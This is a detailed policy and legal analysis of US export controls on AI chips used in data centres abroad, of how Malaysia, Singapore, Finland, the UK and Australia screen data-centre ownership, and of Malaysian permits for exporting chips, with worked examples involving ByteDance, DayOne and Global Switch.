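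Under the *de minimis* rule, US export rules normally don't apply to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts are only a small share of its value. Under § 744.24, a company can't rely on this rule for a server with US-origin AI chips if it knows of a prohibited use, so assembling the server in Taiwan doesn't exempt it.

The destination country matters most when it is one of the five that BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS separately restored older licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover much of Central Asia and the Middle East. Finland, where ByteDance has also booked space with DayOne, is in none of these groups. Delivering there raises no problem with the destination, but the headquarters and remote-access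 requirements apply just as they do in Johor.

Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if someone reports the transactions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the reports are monthly. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file them, so an American tenant should check that its supplier is doing so. The exemption doesn't cover the remote-access requirement, so an American cloud company that can bring chips into Malaysia without a five-country licence may still need a licence because of its Chinese customers.

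The remote-access requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters, wherever the data centre is. Press summaries can mislead on this point. For example, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes new restrictions on data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

### Who receives the chips, and who is the parent

The consignee is the company the goods are going to, which in a rented hall is normally the tenant. The operator's parent company matters mainly for chips that the operator buys. Even if the operator's staff sign for a tenant's deliveries, the shipping papers should name the tenant as the final recipient.

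GDS owned more than half of DayOne until the end of 2024, so from November 2023 a supplier needed a licence to sell AI chips to DayOne anywhere in the world. Now that the two have separated, GDS holds about a fifth of DayOne and is no longer its parent in any ordinary sense. Whether the headquarters requirement still applies to DayOne depends on whether its managers really run the company from Singapore. If they do, a supplier doesn't need a licence under that requirement to sell it chips in Finland, but still needs a five-country licence to sell it chips in Malaysia.

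Bridge Data Centres is owned by an American firm, Bain Capital, so it could qualify for the US exemption if BIS accepts that a private-equity firm, or the fund through which it invests, is an "ultimate parent company". A supplier should get that confirmed in writing before relying on it. DayOne also has a large American shareholder, Coatue, but a 19.5 per cent stake doesn't make Coatue its parent.

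A supplier has to identify the customer's parent company correctly, because an honest mistake may not be a defence. The headquarters requirement originally applied only if the supplier had "knowledge" of the customer's Chinese headquarters or parent. In January 2025 BIS moved the requirement, for the most powerful chips, to a part of the regulations without that condition. After that change, a supplier that believed a false ownership chart could be liable, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). BIS amended the same part again in November 2026, so a supplier's lawyers should check the current wording.

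The move in 2025 also put the headquarters requirement among provisions of the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule, and some suppliers wondered whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed as well. BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, that it had not. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that Nvidia's best chips may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year by then, and that the number is unclear.

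The May guidance allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had, "until further notice". Hogan Lovells take this to mean that continued use would not breach General Prohibition 10, the ban on knowingly dealing with items involved in a violation. The guidance gave no similar assurance to the companies that had shipped the chips. BIS pointed readers to its procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, and Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) reads this as a possible sign of tougher enforcement. The firm advises exporters to review past sales, and to identify each customer's parent and headquarters before shipping anything new.

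### When headquarters and ownership give different answers

Majority Chinese ownership does not determine whether the US headquarters requirement covers a company. The requirement can cover a company even if Chinese investors do not own most of it, and can exclude one even if they do.

| Company | Headquarters | Main owners | Covered by the US headquarters requirement? | Covered if the test were majority Chinese ownership? |
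|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Beijing | Global investors, about 60% by its own account | Yes | Probably not |
| A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore | Singapore | ByteDance | Yes, through its parent | Depends on how the test treats ByteDance |
| GDS | Shanghai | A Temasek company is the largest shareholder | Yes | Probably not |
| DayOne | Singapore | Coatue, Hillhouse and GDS, under 20% each | No, if its managers run it from Singapore | Probably not |
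| A start-up run from Singapore | Singapore | One Chinese citizen, 100% | Probably not, because it has no parent company | Yes |

A host official who screened tenants by the nationality of their shareholders could pass ByteDance and reject the start-up, while US law would support the opposite decision in each case. The start-up would still need a closer look, because if its owner lives in Shenzhen and makes the decisions there, BIS could reasonably say that the company's headquarters is in Shenzhen, whatever its registered address.

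BIS also expects data centres and exporters to check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau. This check is wider than the test for whether a licence is needed. GDS's stake in DayOne doesn't by itself create a licence requirement, but a supplier should record the stake and its reasons for concluding that GDS is not the parent.

### The 50 per cent rule is suspended

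US export controls may soon also include a true ownership test, though it would concern companies on US restriction lists, not Chinese companies in general. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on companies on the Entity List, and on a separate list of military end users, to any business in which they own at least half. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, so the rule is not in force now.

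If the rule returns, the assessor will have to add together the direct and indirect stakes of all listed owners. Kharon, a company that sells ownership data for this kind of screening, explains that BIS copied this method from the US Treasury's sanctions rules. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a compute provider and another owned 25 per cent, the provider would face the same restrictions as its owners, even though neither controls it alone.

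BIS also called a significant minority stake held by a company on the Entity List, or shared leadership with one, a warning sign that calls for more checks. If BIS put GDS on the list, DayOne would fall far below the 50 per cent ownership line, but its suppliers would still have to deal with both warning signs, because GDS holds a minority stake in DayOne and DayOne's chairman runs GDS.

An operator arranging deliveries for early 2027 should run the calculation now, because some customers that the Entity List does not cover today could be covered on the day the suspension ends.

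### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

The remote-access requirement applies above a threshold measured in total processing performance, or TPP. BIS added this measure to the chip controls in October 2023. Its basic unit is the multiply-accumulate operation, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These operations make up most of the computation in AI models.

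TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

The 2 is there because each operation includes a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length largely cancels that advantage. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts. BIS uses the speed for ordinary ("dense") data, which is lower than the speed manufacturers often advertise for data with many zeros.

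Nvidia's H100, for example, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, counting multiplications and additions separately. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,832. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast, so the score is the same. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives about 758 chips. It takes far fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. The figures below come from Nvidia's published speeds.

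| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | About 15,800 | About 760 | 95 servers of eight chips |
| B300 (2025) | About 60,000 | About 200 | Nearly three racks of 72 chips |
| Rubin (2026) | About 140,000 | About 86 | Just over one rack of 72 chips |

The Rubin row uses Nvidia's stated speed for training. Nvidia advertises a higher speed for running finished models, and at that speed 60 chips would be enough to pass the threshold, so a single rack would pass it. An operator with one rack should ask Nvidia for the official TPP before deciding that it needs no licence.

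Some arrangements that were lawful in 2025 would be well above the threshold. Indosat's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, for example, total more than 36 million TPP, which is what the same number of H100s would total.

The largest sites are far above the threshold. *DayOne Nusajaya*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the computing power of DayOne's main Johor campus in October 2026 at the equivalent of 584,000 H100s, with 473 megawatts of power for computing equipment. That is about 9.2 billion TPP, or some 770 times the threshold. Chinese companies would pass the threshold by using about 0.13 per cent of the site's computing power.

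This estimate is much rougher than the comparison makes it look. Epoch AI estimated the power of the cooling equipment from satellite images, and also relied on company statements and assumptions about which chips were available. More than half of its total comes from four buildings that looked mostly complete in April and that it expected to be running by October. If ordinary servers fill some of the halls, the site has far fewer AI chips than Epoch AI estimated. But the legal total for the same chips could be higher, because Epoch AI compared chips by their 8-bit speed and a B300 has its highest TPP at 4 bits. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

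None of this uncertainty affects the practical conclusion, because even if Chinese companies used only one per cent of the estimated computing power, their use would be more than seven times the threshold.

A host official can make a first check from a tenant's power use alone. Epoch AI's figures for the campus's first two buildings imply about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including its share of other equipment, so 760 H100s would need a little over one megawatt. Newer chips would need less power for the same computing capacity. A Chinese tenant that rents several megawatts for AI servers is almost certainly over the threshold.

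### What counts towards the threshold

A company can't avoid the requirement just by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. BIS adds up the computing at "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Large cloud companies commonly run neighbouring sites this way. Two sites do not seem to count as linked just because they have the same owner or both connect to the internet.

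Indirect supply counts too (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, a Korean news report). If a Singapore reseller rents 800 H100s from a data centre and passes them on to a company in Hangzhou, the data centre is supplying that company. The requirement depends on knowledge, but a provider that had good reason to suspect the reseller would find it hard to argue that it didn't know.

It is less clear whether BIS combines different Chinese customers' usage. BIS's explanation refers to access for "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If three unrelated Chinese firms each use 300 H100s in one data centre, each is far below the threshold, but their combined usage exceeds it. Until BIS clarifies this, the cautious approach is to count their usage together.

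The use of a chip can change long after delivery. Suppose a provider buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. Under the rule, this change is a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or another company, must apply, even if it took no part in the original purchase. An operator that only supplies space and power would rarely make the transfer, but its contract should set out who applies and who tells it about the change.

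Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social-media app plays next, are exempt from the remote-access requirement. BIS considers them a lesser threat to national security. The exemption matters greatly for ByteDance, whose main business depends on such a system. But a ByteDance subsidiary that wanted to buy the chips itself would still need a licence under the headquarters requirement, even if it used them only to recommend videos. Because the same chips can also train a language model, the exemption's effectiveness depends on the quality of the evidence about what they actually run.

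Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by that date is not enough, so a provider that applies in late January may have to cut its Chinese customers back below the threshold while it waits.

BIS will decide applications case by case. A January 2026 rule on licences to sell certain AI chips to China gives some idea of what it may look for. Under that rule, applicants must list remote users that are based in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent is. They must also show that the company receiving the chips checks its customers rigorously enough to keep out unauthorised remote users. A data centre preparing for February could start by compiling the same list.

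### One Johor building, four tenants

To see how the requirements apply, suppose an operator headquartered in Singapore runs a data centre in Johor with four tenants, and a Chinese company holds 19 per cent of the operator's shares. For simplicity, assume all the tenants' AI chips are H100s.

- A US cloud company has 4,000. Its Chinese customers use 500 of them, and 400 more at a linked site in Singapore.
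- ByteDance, through a Singapore subsidiary, runs ordinary servers of its own and rents 3,000 H100s from a Malaysian leasing company.
- A Singapore compute provider has 2,000 and rents 300 to each of three Chinese customers.
- A Malaysian bank has 200, which it uses to detect fraud.

Each tenant now wants more chips.

| Tenant | Licence for new chips of its own? | Computing for Chinese companies |
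|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | Not under the five-country requirement, if its supplier reports | 14.2 million TPP over two linked sites: licence needed |
| ByteDance | Yes, even for one chip | 47.5 million TPP: licence needed, unless the work is commercial recommendation |
| Singapore compute provider | Yes, because the chips are going to Malaysia | 14.2 million TPP together, 4.7 million for each customer: depends on whether BIS adds them up |
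| Malaysian bank | Yes, because the chips are going to Malaysia | None |

Customs paperwork is easiest for the US cloud company, but it could easily miss its remote-access problem. Its Johor team sees 500 chips being used by Chinese users, well below the threshold, and can learn about the rest only by asking colleagues in Singapore.

The licences required for ByteDance's use of the chips depend on who owns them. The leasing company owns the 3,000 H100s and has no Chinese parent, so its supplier needed no licence under the headquarters requirement. The leasing company now has until 17 February to get a remote-access licence or satisfy itself that ByteDance uses the chips for recommendation. If ByteDance bought the chips from the leasing company, the sale would need a licence under both the headquarters and the five-country requirements, even though the servers would not move.

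The Singapore provider could avoid the remote-access question by taking back 150 chips from its Chinese customers, leaving them with 750 chips, or 11.9 million TPP. It would also have to be sure that no other customer was reselling to a Chinese company. It would still need a five-country licence for its new chips.

The Malaysian bank faces a new licensing burden although it has no connection to China. If a Chinese company bought the bank, it would become the bank's ultimate parent, and each later delivery would also need a licence under the headquarters requirement. A 30 per cent Chinese stake would not normally trigger that requirement.

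The 19 per cent shareholder has not affected any of the answers so far. It would become relevant if the operator bought its own AI chips. On these facts, a supplier would then treat the operator much as it treats the Singapore provider.

The way BIS describes the requirement creates a more serious problem for the operator. A supplier needs a licence for chips "destined for use in data centers" that will provide significant computing to Chinese companies. Read literally, the requirement depends on what the whole data centre provides, not on what the particular chips do. If the whole building counts as one data centre, ByteDance's use alone puts it over the threshold, and every later delivery of AI chips could need a remote-access licence, including deliveries for the bank.

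BIS may not have intended this result, which would penalise tenants because of who their neighbours are. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and an operator with many tenants has even more reason to do so. It could give a tenant like ByteDance its own building, with no shared computing network. It could also use the public comment period on the rule, which runs until 19 January 2027, to ask BIS to confirm that each tenant's independent installation counts as a separate data centre.

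### What a host country risks

In the rule, BIS warns governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond by imposing import restrictions, adding licence requirements for chips or lowering their standing in the US export-control system. It can also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving exports.

An Entity List designation affects the company that BIS blames, whereas import restrictions could affect exporters of furniture or palm oil that have nothing to do with data centres. A trade ministry therefore has a reason to care about a data centre's US licences even where its own law doesn't require them. Because the US will judge what counts as toleration, a host government would benefit from keeping a dated record of its inspections, its questions to operators and its replies to US requests.

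### Objections to the rule

Some of the criticism concerns who wrote the rule and how. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule is still binding, because BIS issued it and can enforce it. But its details may be harder to settle, because the officials who answer an operator's questions didn't choose the wording.

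BIS also imposed the rule without asking for comments first. The Export Control Reform Act allows this, and BIS did the same with its main chip controls in 2022 and 2023. Johnson cites the American Action Forum, a policy group, which says that agencies often reserve such "interim final" rules for emergencies. Months of notice would have given buyers time to stock up, but without prior consultation, operators have to comply with unclear provisions, such as those on aggregation, while BIS is still collecting comments on them.

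Critics could argue that the threshold is too low. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months. An H800 has the same TPP as an H100, so the cluster's total TPP was about 32 million, nearly three times the threshold. A developer limited to 757 of the same chips would have needed about five months for the same run. Leading models now take far more computing, so a Chinese company just below the threshold could not easily keep up with them. Many companies above the threshold will not be training such models, and BIS would have to identify them through licensing.

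The threshold arguably also leaves too much room. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites and stay below the limit at all of them. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but quite well for running a finished model, since each site can hold its own copy and answer different users. BIS says it wants to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models, but the threshold is much better suited to restricting training.

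Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg, according to 박, that he expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in South-East Asia. The likely size of that effect depends on how many licences BIS grants, and BIS has barely begun to decide on applications.

The hardest legal dispute is over BIS's new statements about earlier deployments for Chinese companies. An operator that relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions can fairly object to learning later that BIS sees the matter differently.

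BIS has a stronger case against some of these deployments than others. The opinions didn't protect a Chinese subsidiary that received the chips itself, a buyer that lied about who would own them, or a provider that knew its customer was doing military work. An operator worried about its record should sort its old contracts by who owned the chips and what the supplier was told, and take legal advice on whether to disclose the doubtful ones.

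The same dispute affects services that began before the rule and are still running. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers. Taking on a new Chinese customer arguably changes a chip's use and so counts as a transfer. For a customer served since 2024, only the rule changed on 19 November 2026. This may be why BIS threatens data centres that miss the February deadline with "future export restrictions" instead of declaring the old service a violation. An operator with no plans to buy more chips might risk arguing in court that continuing a service is not a transfer, but one that is still expanding would be unwise to rely on that argument because it needs BIS's approval for its next delivery.

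## Approving the owner: how host countries screen foreign investment in data centres

US rules determine whether a supplier may send AI chips to a data centre abroad. The host country decides under its own law whether a foreign company may own the building. It can usually check the owner when a company applies to open a site and when an investor buys into an existing one.

Most of the laws behind these reviews aim to protect the host's data and services. Governments worry that a foreign owner could read files ministries keep in the building, or switch off systems banks and hospitals need. Diversion of US chips is a separate problem that mainly harms American policy. The data on the chips usually belongs to the Chinese company using them, and the owner of the building may have no say over what the chips are used for. A Johor site that stores nothing for the Malaysian government could easily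 pass a review meant to protect Malaysian data, and a Chinese developer could then train its models there.

### Who has to apply, and at what stake

| Regime | What needs approval or notice | Stakes that count | Indirect ownership | New sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Approval for new and expanded projects | No general threshold | No general test | Yes |
| Singapore (Act passed October 2026) | Licence to operate; notice of ownership changes | 5%, rising or falling | Yes, including people who direct the board without shares | Yes, from 3 MW |
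| Finland, law in force | Approval or voluntary filing, depending on the sector | One-tenth, one-third and half of the votes | Equivalent influence counts | No |
| Finland, draft for spring 2027 | Approval before the deal closes | The same, plus 66.6% and 90% | Yes, from 10% | Yes, from about 100 MW |
| EU regulation, from January 2028 | Approval before the deal closes, in sensitive sectors | Member states set them | Yes, through EU companies that non-EU investors control | Member states may include them |
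| United Kingdom | Approval before completion, in 17 sensitive areas | Increases to more than 25%, more than 50%, and 75% or more | Yes, through chains of majority stakes | Not under the notification duty |
| Australia | Approval for stakes in businesses that matter to national security | Generally 10%, or less if the stake brings influence | Yes | Yes, for such businesses |

None of these thresholds depends on whether the investor is Chinese. Finland's current law generally covers investors from outside the EU and its close trading partners, so DayOne, which is run from Singapore, is a foreign investor there no matter how small GDS's stake is. The UK's law covers British buyers too. Chinese ownership matters later, when officials assess the risk.

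Malaysia's screening focuses on the project rather than the owner. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) evaluates every application to build or expand a data centre, and a task force led by the trade ministry coordinates policy. MIDA said in 2026 that the task force had become highly selective, favouring operators that show "genuine sustainability and long term commitment". Malaysia limits foreign ownership in some sectors, such as communications and energy supply, but the law firm Mallesons does not list data centres among them. The country appears to have no general security review of owners.

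Malaysia also has an economic reason to avoid a review of foreign investors. US-China tension has made it attractive as a neutral destination for data-centre investors from both sides, according to the *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026) from AMRO, a regional economic research office. A review that singled out Chinese owners would put that advantage at risk.

Singapore's government will soon learn much more about who owns the country's data centres. Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026, and it will take effect on a date the minister appoints. Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres are large enough to need a licence with security duties. The ownership rules are attached to a separate licence, mainly about energy use, that every commercial data centre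 of 3 megawatts or more will need.

The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) requires an operator to tell the regulator within seven days of learning that a shareholder's stake has reached 5 per cent or dropped below it. The operator must also report anyone who starts directing the board from outside, with or without shares. The regulator doesn't approve share purchases in advance, but it can refuse to grant or renew a licence on national-security grounds. It can also attach any conditions it chooses and change them later, normally after allowing at least 28 days for objections.

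Some companies objected that a 5 per cent threshold for notification was too low, because passive funds with such stakes may have no say in running a data centre. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) kept the figure, which the country already uses in finance, telecoms and energy, in its reply, *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026). The ministry has the better case, because sending a notice takes an operator little effort, and officials who first hear about a shareholder at 25 per cent learn of the stake after most of it has been acquired.

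Without a duty to notify, a host may struggle to find out who runs a site, and finding the shareholders behind the operator is harder still. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) found 775 data-centre projects outside the United States in public sources, but could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of them. That share is rough because they collected the data in 2024, largely from press reports and government announcements.

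Singapore's Significant Investments Review Act of 2024 requires buyers to get approval before their stake in a company reaches thresholds such as 25 or 50 per cent, but only if the minister has designated that company. The first nine designated companies were mostly in defence engineering and oil, according to the trade publication AJOT. If any other company has acted against Singapore's national security, the minister can review an ownership deal involving it for up to two years after the deal, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2024).

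### Finland, the EU and the United Kingdom

Finland's current screening law, from 2012, was written for takeovers. Outside defence and security work, a foreign buyer can often choose whether to file, and a company that builds a new data centre has nothing to file. An operator like DayOne, which grows mainly by building, can therefore become large in Finland without a review of its owners.

The government published a draft replacement law in June 2026. Krogerus' *Towards a Significant Reform of Foreign Direct Investment Screening in Finland* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that filing would become compulsory for every business the law covers. Officials would normally have 45 days for a first review. They could treat board seats, vetoes or other means of pressure as equivalent to votes, so they could consider the special rights that a former parent often keeps. In September, Krogerus (2026)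 described the new data centres the law would cover as broadly those with a potential capacity of at least 100 megawatts. A 90-megawatt site could fall outside that part of the law and still hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

The EU has set minimum screening rules for all its members. Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026) reports that members must screen investment in sectors including digital infrastructure and AI, though each country still makes its own decisions. The rules apply in full from 17 January 2028, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. They also make clear that a purchase by an EU company counts as foreign if a non-EU investor controls that company (Noerr, *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation*). A Chinese group therefore can't avoid review by buying through a subsidiary in Luxembourg.

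The UK plans to require notification of deals involving data centres of any size that a company runs for others. Some respondents to the government's consultation asked for a minimum size. Ministers refused in the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), because some small sites are used for critical work and one group could buy many small sites one after another. The existing rules, which cover a narrower set of data businesses, stay in force until the new regulations take effect. The law firm Reed Smith points out that completing a notifiable deal without approval is a crime.

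Refusals are rare. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the UK receives about 1,000 notifications a year but imposed remedies on fewer than 50 deals between January 2022 and April 2026, including seven prohibitions. Finland has never prohibited a deal. The number of refusals understates the effect of screening, however, because some investors in Finland withdrew their applications after preliminary talks with the ministry, and others presumably never apply.

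### Global Switch: seven years of conditions

Australia has tested ownership conditions on a working data centre. Global Switch, a London company, owned two adjoining sites in central Sydney where government departments kept sensitive files. In December 2016, Global Switch's parent sold 49 per cent of the company to a Chinese consortium for A$4 billion, according to the trade publication ARN. The Chinese steelmaker Jiangsu Shagang became the majority shareholder in August 2019, Data Center Dynamics reports.

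The government attached conditions to the 2016 deal through the Foreign Investment Review Board, which advises the treasurer. According to Allens (2024), a law firm that later advised Global Switch, the Sydney business had to operate as a separate company behind strict ring-fencing. Global Switch received the economic benefits of owning it, while its former owner kept the legal title. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) says foreign-investment conditions can also restrict the involvement of people who are not Australian citizens.

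The New Daily's *Defence files to be moved out of data hub after Chinese buy-in* (2017) reported that by June 2017 the defence department planned to move its files to a government-owned site in 2020, at a cost of up to A$200 million, even though Global Switch had assured it that the files were secure.

Australia's Department of Defence took much longer to leave Global Switch's data centre than planned. iTnews' *Defence delays Global Switch data centre exit by up to five years* reports that the department took out a new A$53.5 million lease running to September 2025. In iTnews' *PM defends Defence's delayed Global Switch data centre exit*, Australia's prime minister said the department still had full control of its own data halls, with a security presence day and night, remote cameras and regular audits. According to iTnews' *Defence vacates Global Switch a year ahead of lease expiry*, the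 department removed its most sensitive data in May 2020, while the less sensitive data stayed for about four more years.

In October 2024 the Australian asset manager HMC Capital agreed to buy the Sydney business for about A$2 billion (How, *China-linked investors offload Sydney data centre for $2b*). The most sensitive defence files had left the site more than four years earlier, so the sale came too late to protect them. It mainly helped the business, which would no longer have a Chinese owner when it sought government tenants. Allens says the split between legal and economic ownership made the sale considerably more complicated.

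The conditions gave the government time. They kept legal title to the Sydney business out of Chinese hands even after Shagang gained its majority, and they let the department move in stages with its own guards in place. But the department still chose to leave, and the public paid for both the move and the extra lease. A host government that stores its secrets in a data centre may want to leave if the owner changes, so it should negotiate the right to do so at the start.

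Neither the ring-fencing nor the sale would have done much about diverted chips, because under either owner a tenant could have installed AI servers in Sydney and rented them to a company in China.

### When a Chinese majority falls below 20 per cent

Suppose an operator has a site in each of these countries, and its Chinese parent's stake falls from 52.7 per cent to 19.4 per cent, as GDS's stake in DayOne did. Two new investors then each hold about 19.5 per cent.

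In Malaysia, no authority has to review a change in a data centre operator's shareholders. Such a change is neither a new project nor an expansion, so the operator has no reason to apply to the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA). MIDA might learn of the change when the operator next applies to build, but only if applicants have to name their shareholders. For a company growing as fast as DayOne, the next application could come soon.

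The UK could miss the change because control would pass from one company to three almost equal shareholders without any compulsory filing. Only an increase in a stake can trigger the duty to notify, so the Chinese parent doesn't have to report its reduced stake, and both new investors stay below the 25 per cent threshold. Ministers can still call in a deal that gives an investor material influence, but only if they learn of it. UK law also traces indirect ownership through majority stakes, so if the operator later bought a British data centre, the former Chinese parent would no longer count as an indirect buyer.

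Singapore's new Bill adds a shareholder's interests to those of its "associates", which include any company in which it controls at least 20 per cent of the votes. An operator like DayOne would typically hold its licence through a wholly owned local subsidiary. With 52.7 per cent of the parent company, GDS would count as controlling the whole subsidiary, but it appears that it would not with 19.4 per cent. After a drop to that level, the operator would have to report within seven days that GDS had ceased to be a 5 per cent controller, and might never have to mention GDS again.

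The Bill also adds the votes of a shareholder's own directors to the shareholder's total, so if GDS's directors personally held another 0.6 per cent of DayOne's votes, GDS would be back at 20 per cent and the link would be restored. The link would also remain if DayOne's board were accustomed to following GDS's wishes. An official who receives such a notice should therefore ask for the directors' personal holdings before closing the file.

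In Finland the operator stays under scrutiny because it is still foreign. The fall in the Chinese shareholder's stake needs no filing, but each new investor has crossed the 10 per cent threshold. The new investors would have to apply under the draft law if the site is sensitive enough and officials treat shares in the parent company as influence over the Finnish company. Officials could then see the full list of shareholders, including the Chinese one. They would also review the operator's next large building project, whoever owned the operator.

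If European funds bought control of an EU-based operator, a Chinese investor with 19.4 per cent would probably not control it. Under the EU's minimum rules, the operator's next purchase would then no longer count as foreign, so scrutiny could end unless a member state chose to review the purchase under stricter national rules.

In Australia, the new investors would generally need approval because each holds more than 10 per cent. The government's wording of the old conditions would determine whether they lapsed when the Chinese stake shrank. At Global Switch, the ring-fencing lasted until the sale.

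### Writing conditions with chips in mind

A host can use its approval powers against diversion even if the law behind them has another purpose. Singapore's regulator can attach any conditions it chooses to a data-centre licence, and the UK can impose conditions on an acquisition, block it or unwind it, as Hill Dickinson's *Upcoming changes to the National Security and Investment Act* explains. But a condition written to protect data will often fail to prevent diversion of the chips. For example, barring foreign citizens from a data hall keeps them away from the servers but does not stop customers in Shanghai from using them remotely.

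Conditions placed on an owner also tend to lapse when the owner sells. This makes sense for conditions that protect data, because the sale removes the concern about that owner, but less sense for those meant to prevent chip diversion, because tenants usually stay when a building is sold. A host country concerned about diversion should attach its conditions to the site's licence, so that they bind each new owner.

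Conditions tied to a percentage of ownership end too early, because a former parent's other links to the operator can outlast its majority stake. A better condition would last until the operator shows that each of those links has ended. It could also require the operator to report any fall in a former parent's stake. When an operator applies to expand, Malaysia could get much of this information without a new law by asking for a current list of shareholders and copies of any ownership notices the operator files in Singapore.

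Conditions on a data centre's owner can't cover everything in the building. Singapore's digital ministry says its security requirements won't cover customers' equipment that is beyond the operator's control. This is reasonable when the aim is to keep services running, but in a rented hall that equipment includes the AI chips. An approval can at most require the operator to include inspection and reporting duties in its leases.

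Governments may hesitate to ask for so much. Members of Singapore's parliament worried that the new requirements could drive investment to regional rivals, the nearest of which, Johor, is just across the strait. But a host's bargaining power is rarely greater than it is before approval. Once the data centre is full and the local grid, jobs and tax revenue depend on it, a threat to withdraw its licence is much less credible.

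## Controlling the chips: host-country permits and customs checks

After approving a data centre's owner, a host country still has to control the servers that tenants bring in. Its main tool is export control, which is meant to keep dangerous goods from reaching the wrong buyer abroad. This works reasonably well against a trader who ships AI chips on to China, but does little about chips that stay in the country and pass to new owners or users.

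### One shipment through Malaysia

Suppose a leasing company in Kuala Lumpur buys 16 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, from a supplier in Taiwan and installs them in a Johor data centre. Later it moves eight of the servers to a site near Kuala Lumpur and rents them to a company in Hangzhou. When the rental ends, it sells them to another Malaysian company, which ships them to Shenzhen.

| Step | Malaysian law | US law |
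|---|---|---|
| Arrival from Taiwan | Customs declaration, no chip licence | Licence |
| Move to the second site | Nothing | Usually nothing, unless a licence names the site |
| Rental to the Hangzhou company | Nothing | Nothing for 64 chips, which are far below the remote-access threshold |
| Sale to another Malaysian company | Nothing | Licence, because the sale is a transfer |
| Shipment to Shenzhen | Notice, permit and customs declaration | Reexport licence |

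Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The leasing company only has to make an ordinary customs declaration, with the importer's name, the value and a tariff heading. Tariff headings distinguish computers from loose chips, but not AI servers from ordinary ones. Customs can therefore have a record of every imported server and still be unable to list the AI chips.

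Declared value and weight can help customs officers identify AI servers. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, many times as much as most ordinary servers. Sorting old declarations by value per machine should turn up many of the AI servers, unless the importer undervalued them or brought them in as parts.

Malaysia's export-control law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010, covers export, transhipment, transit and brokering, so a company does not need a permit under it to truck servers from Johor to Kuala Lumpur or sell them to another local company. Shipping the servers to Sabah or Sarawak, the Malaysian states on Borneo, would require a customs form but no chip permit.

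### The permit to take chips out

The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) extended the Act to AI chips on 14 July 2025 under section 12, a "catch-all" provision for goods that are not on the country's list of strategic items. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) applies to exports, goods in transit through Malaysia, and transhipment, the transfer of goods there to another ship or aircraft. It doesn't mention brokering, so a Kuala Lumpur trader who arranges for servers to go straight from Taiwan to Shenzhen appears to fall outside it.

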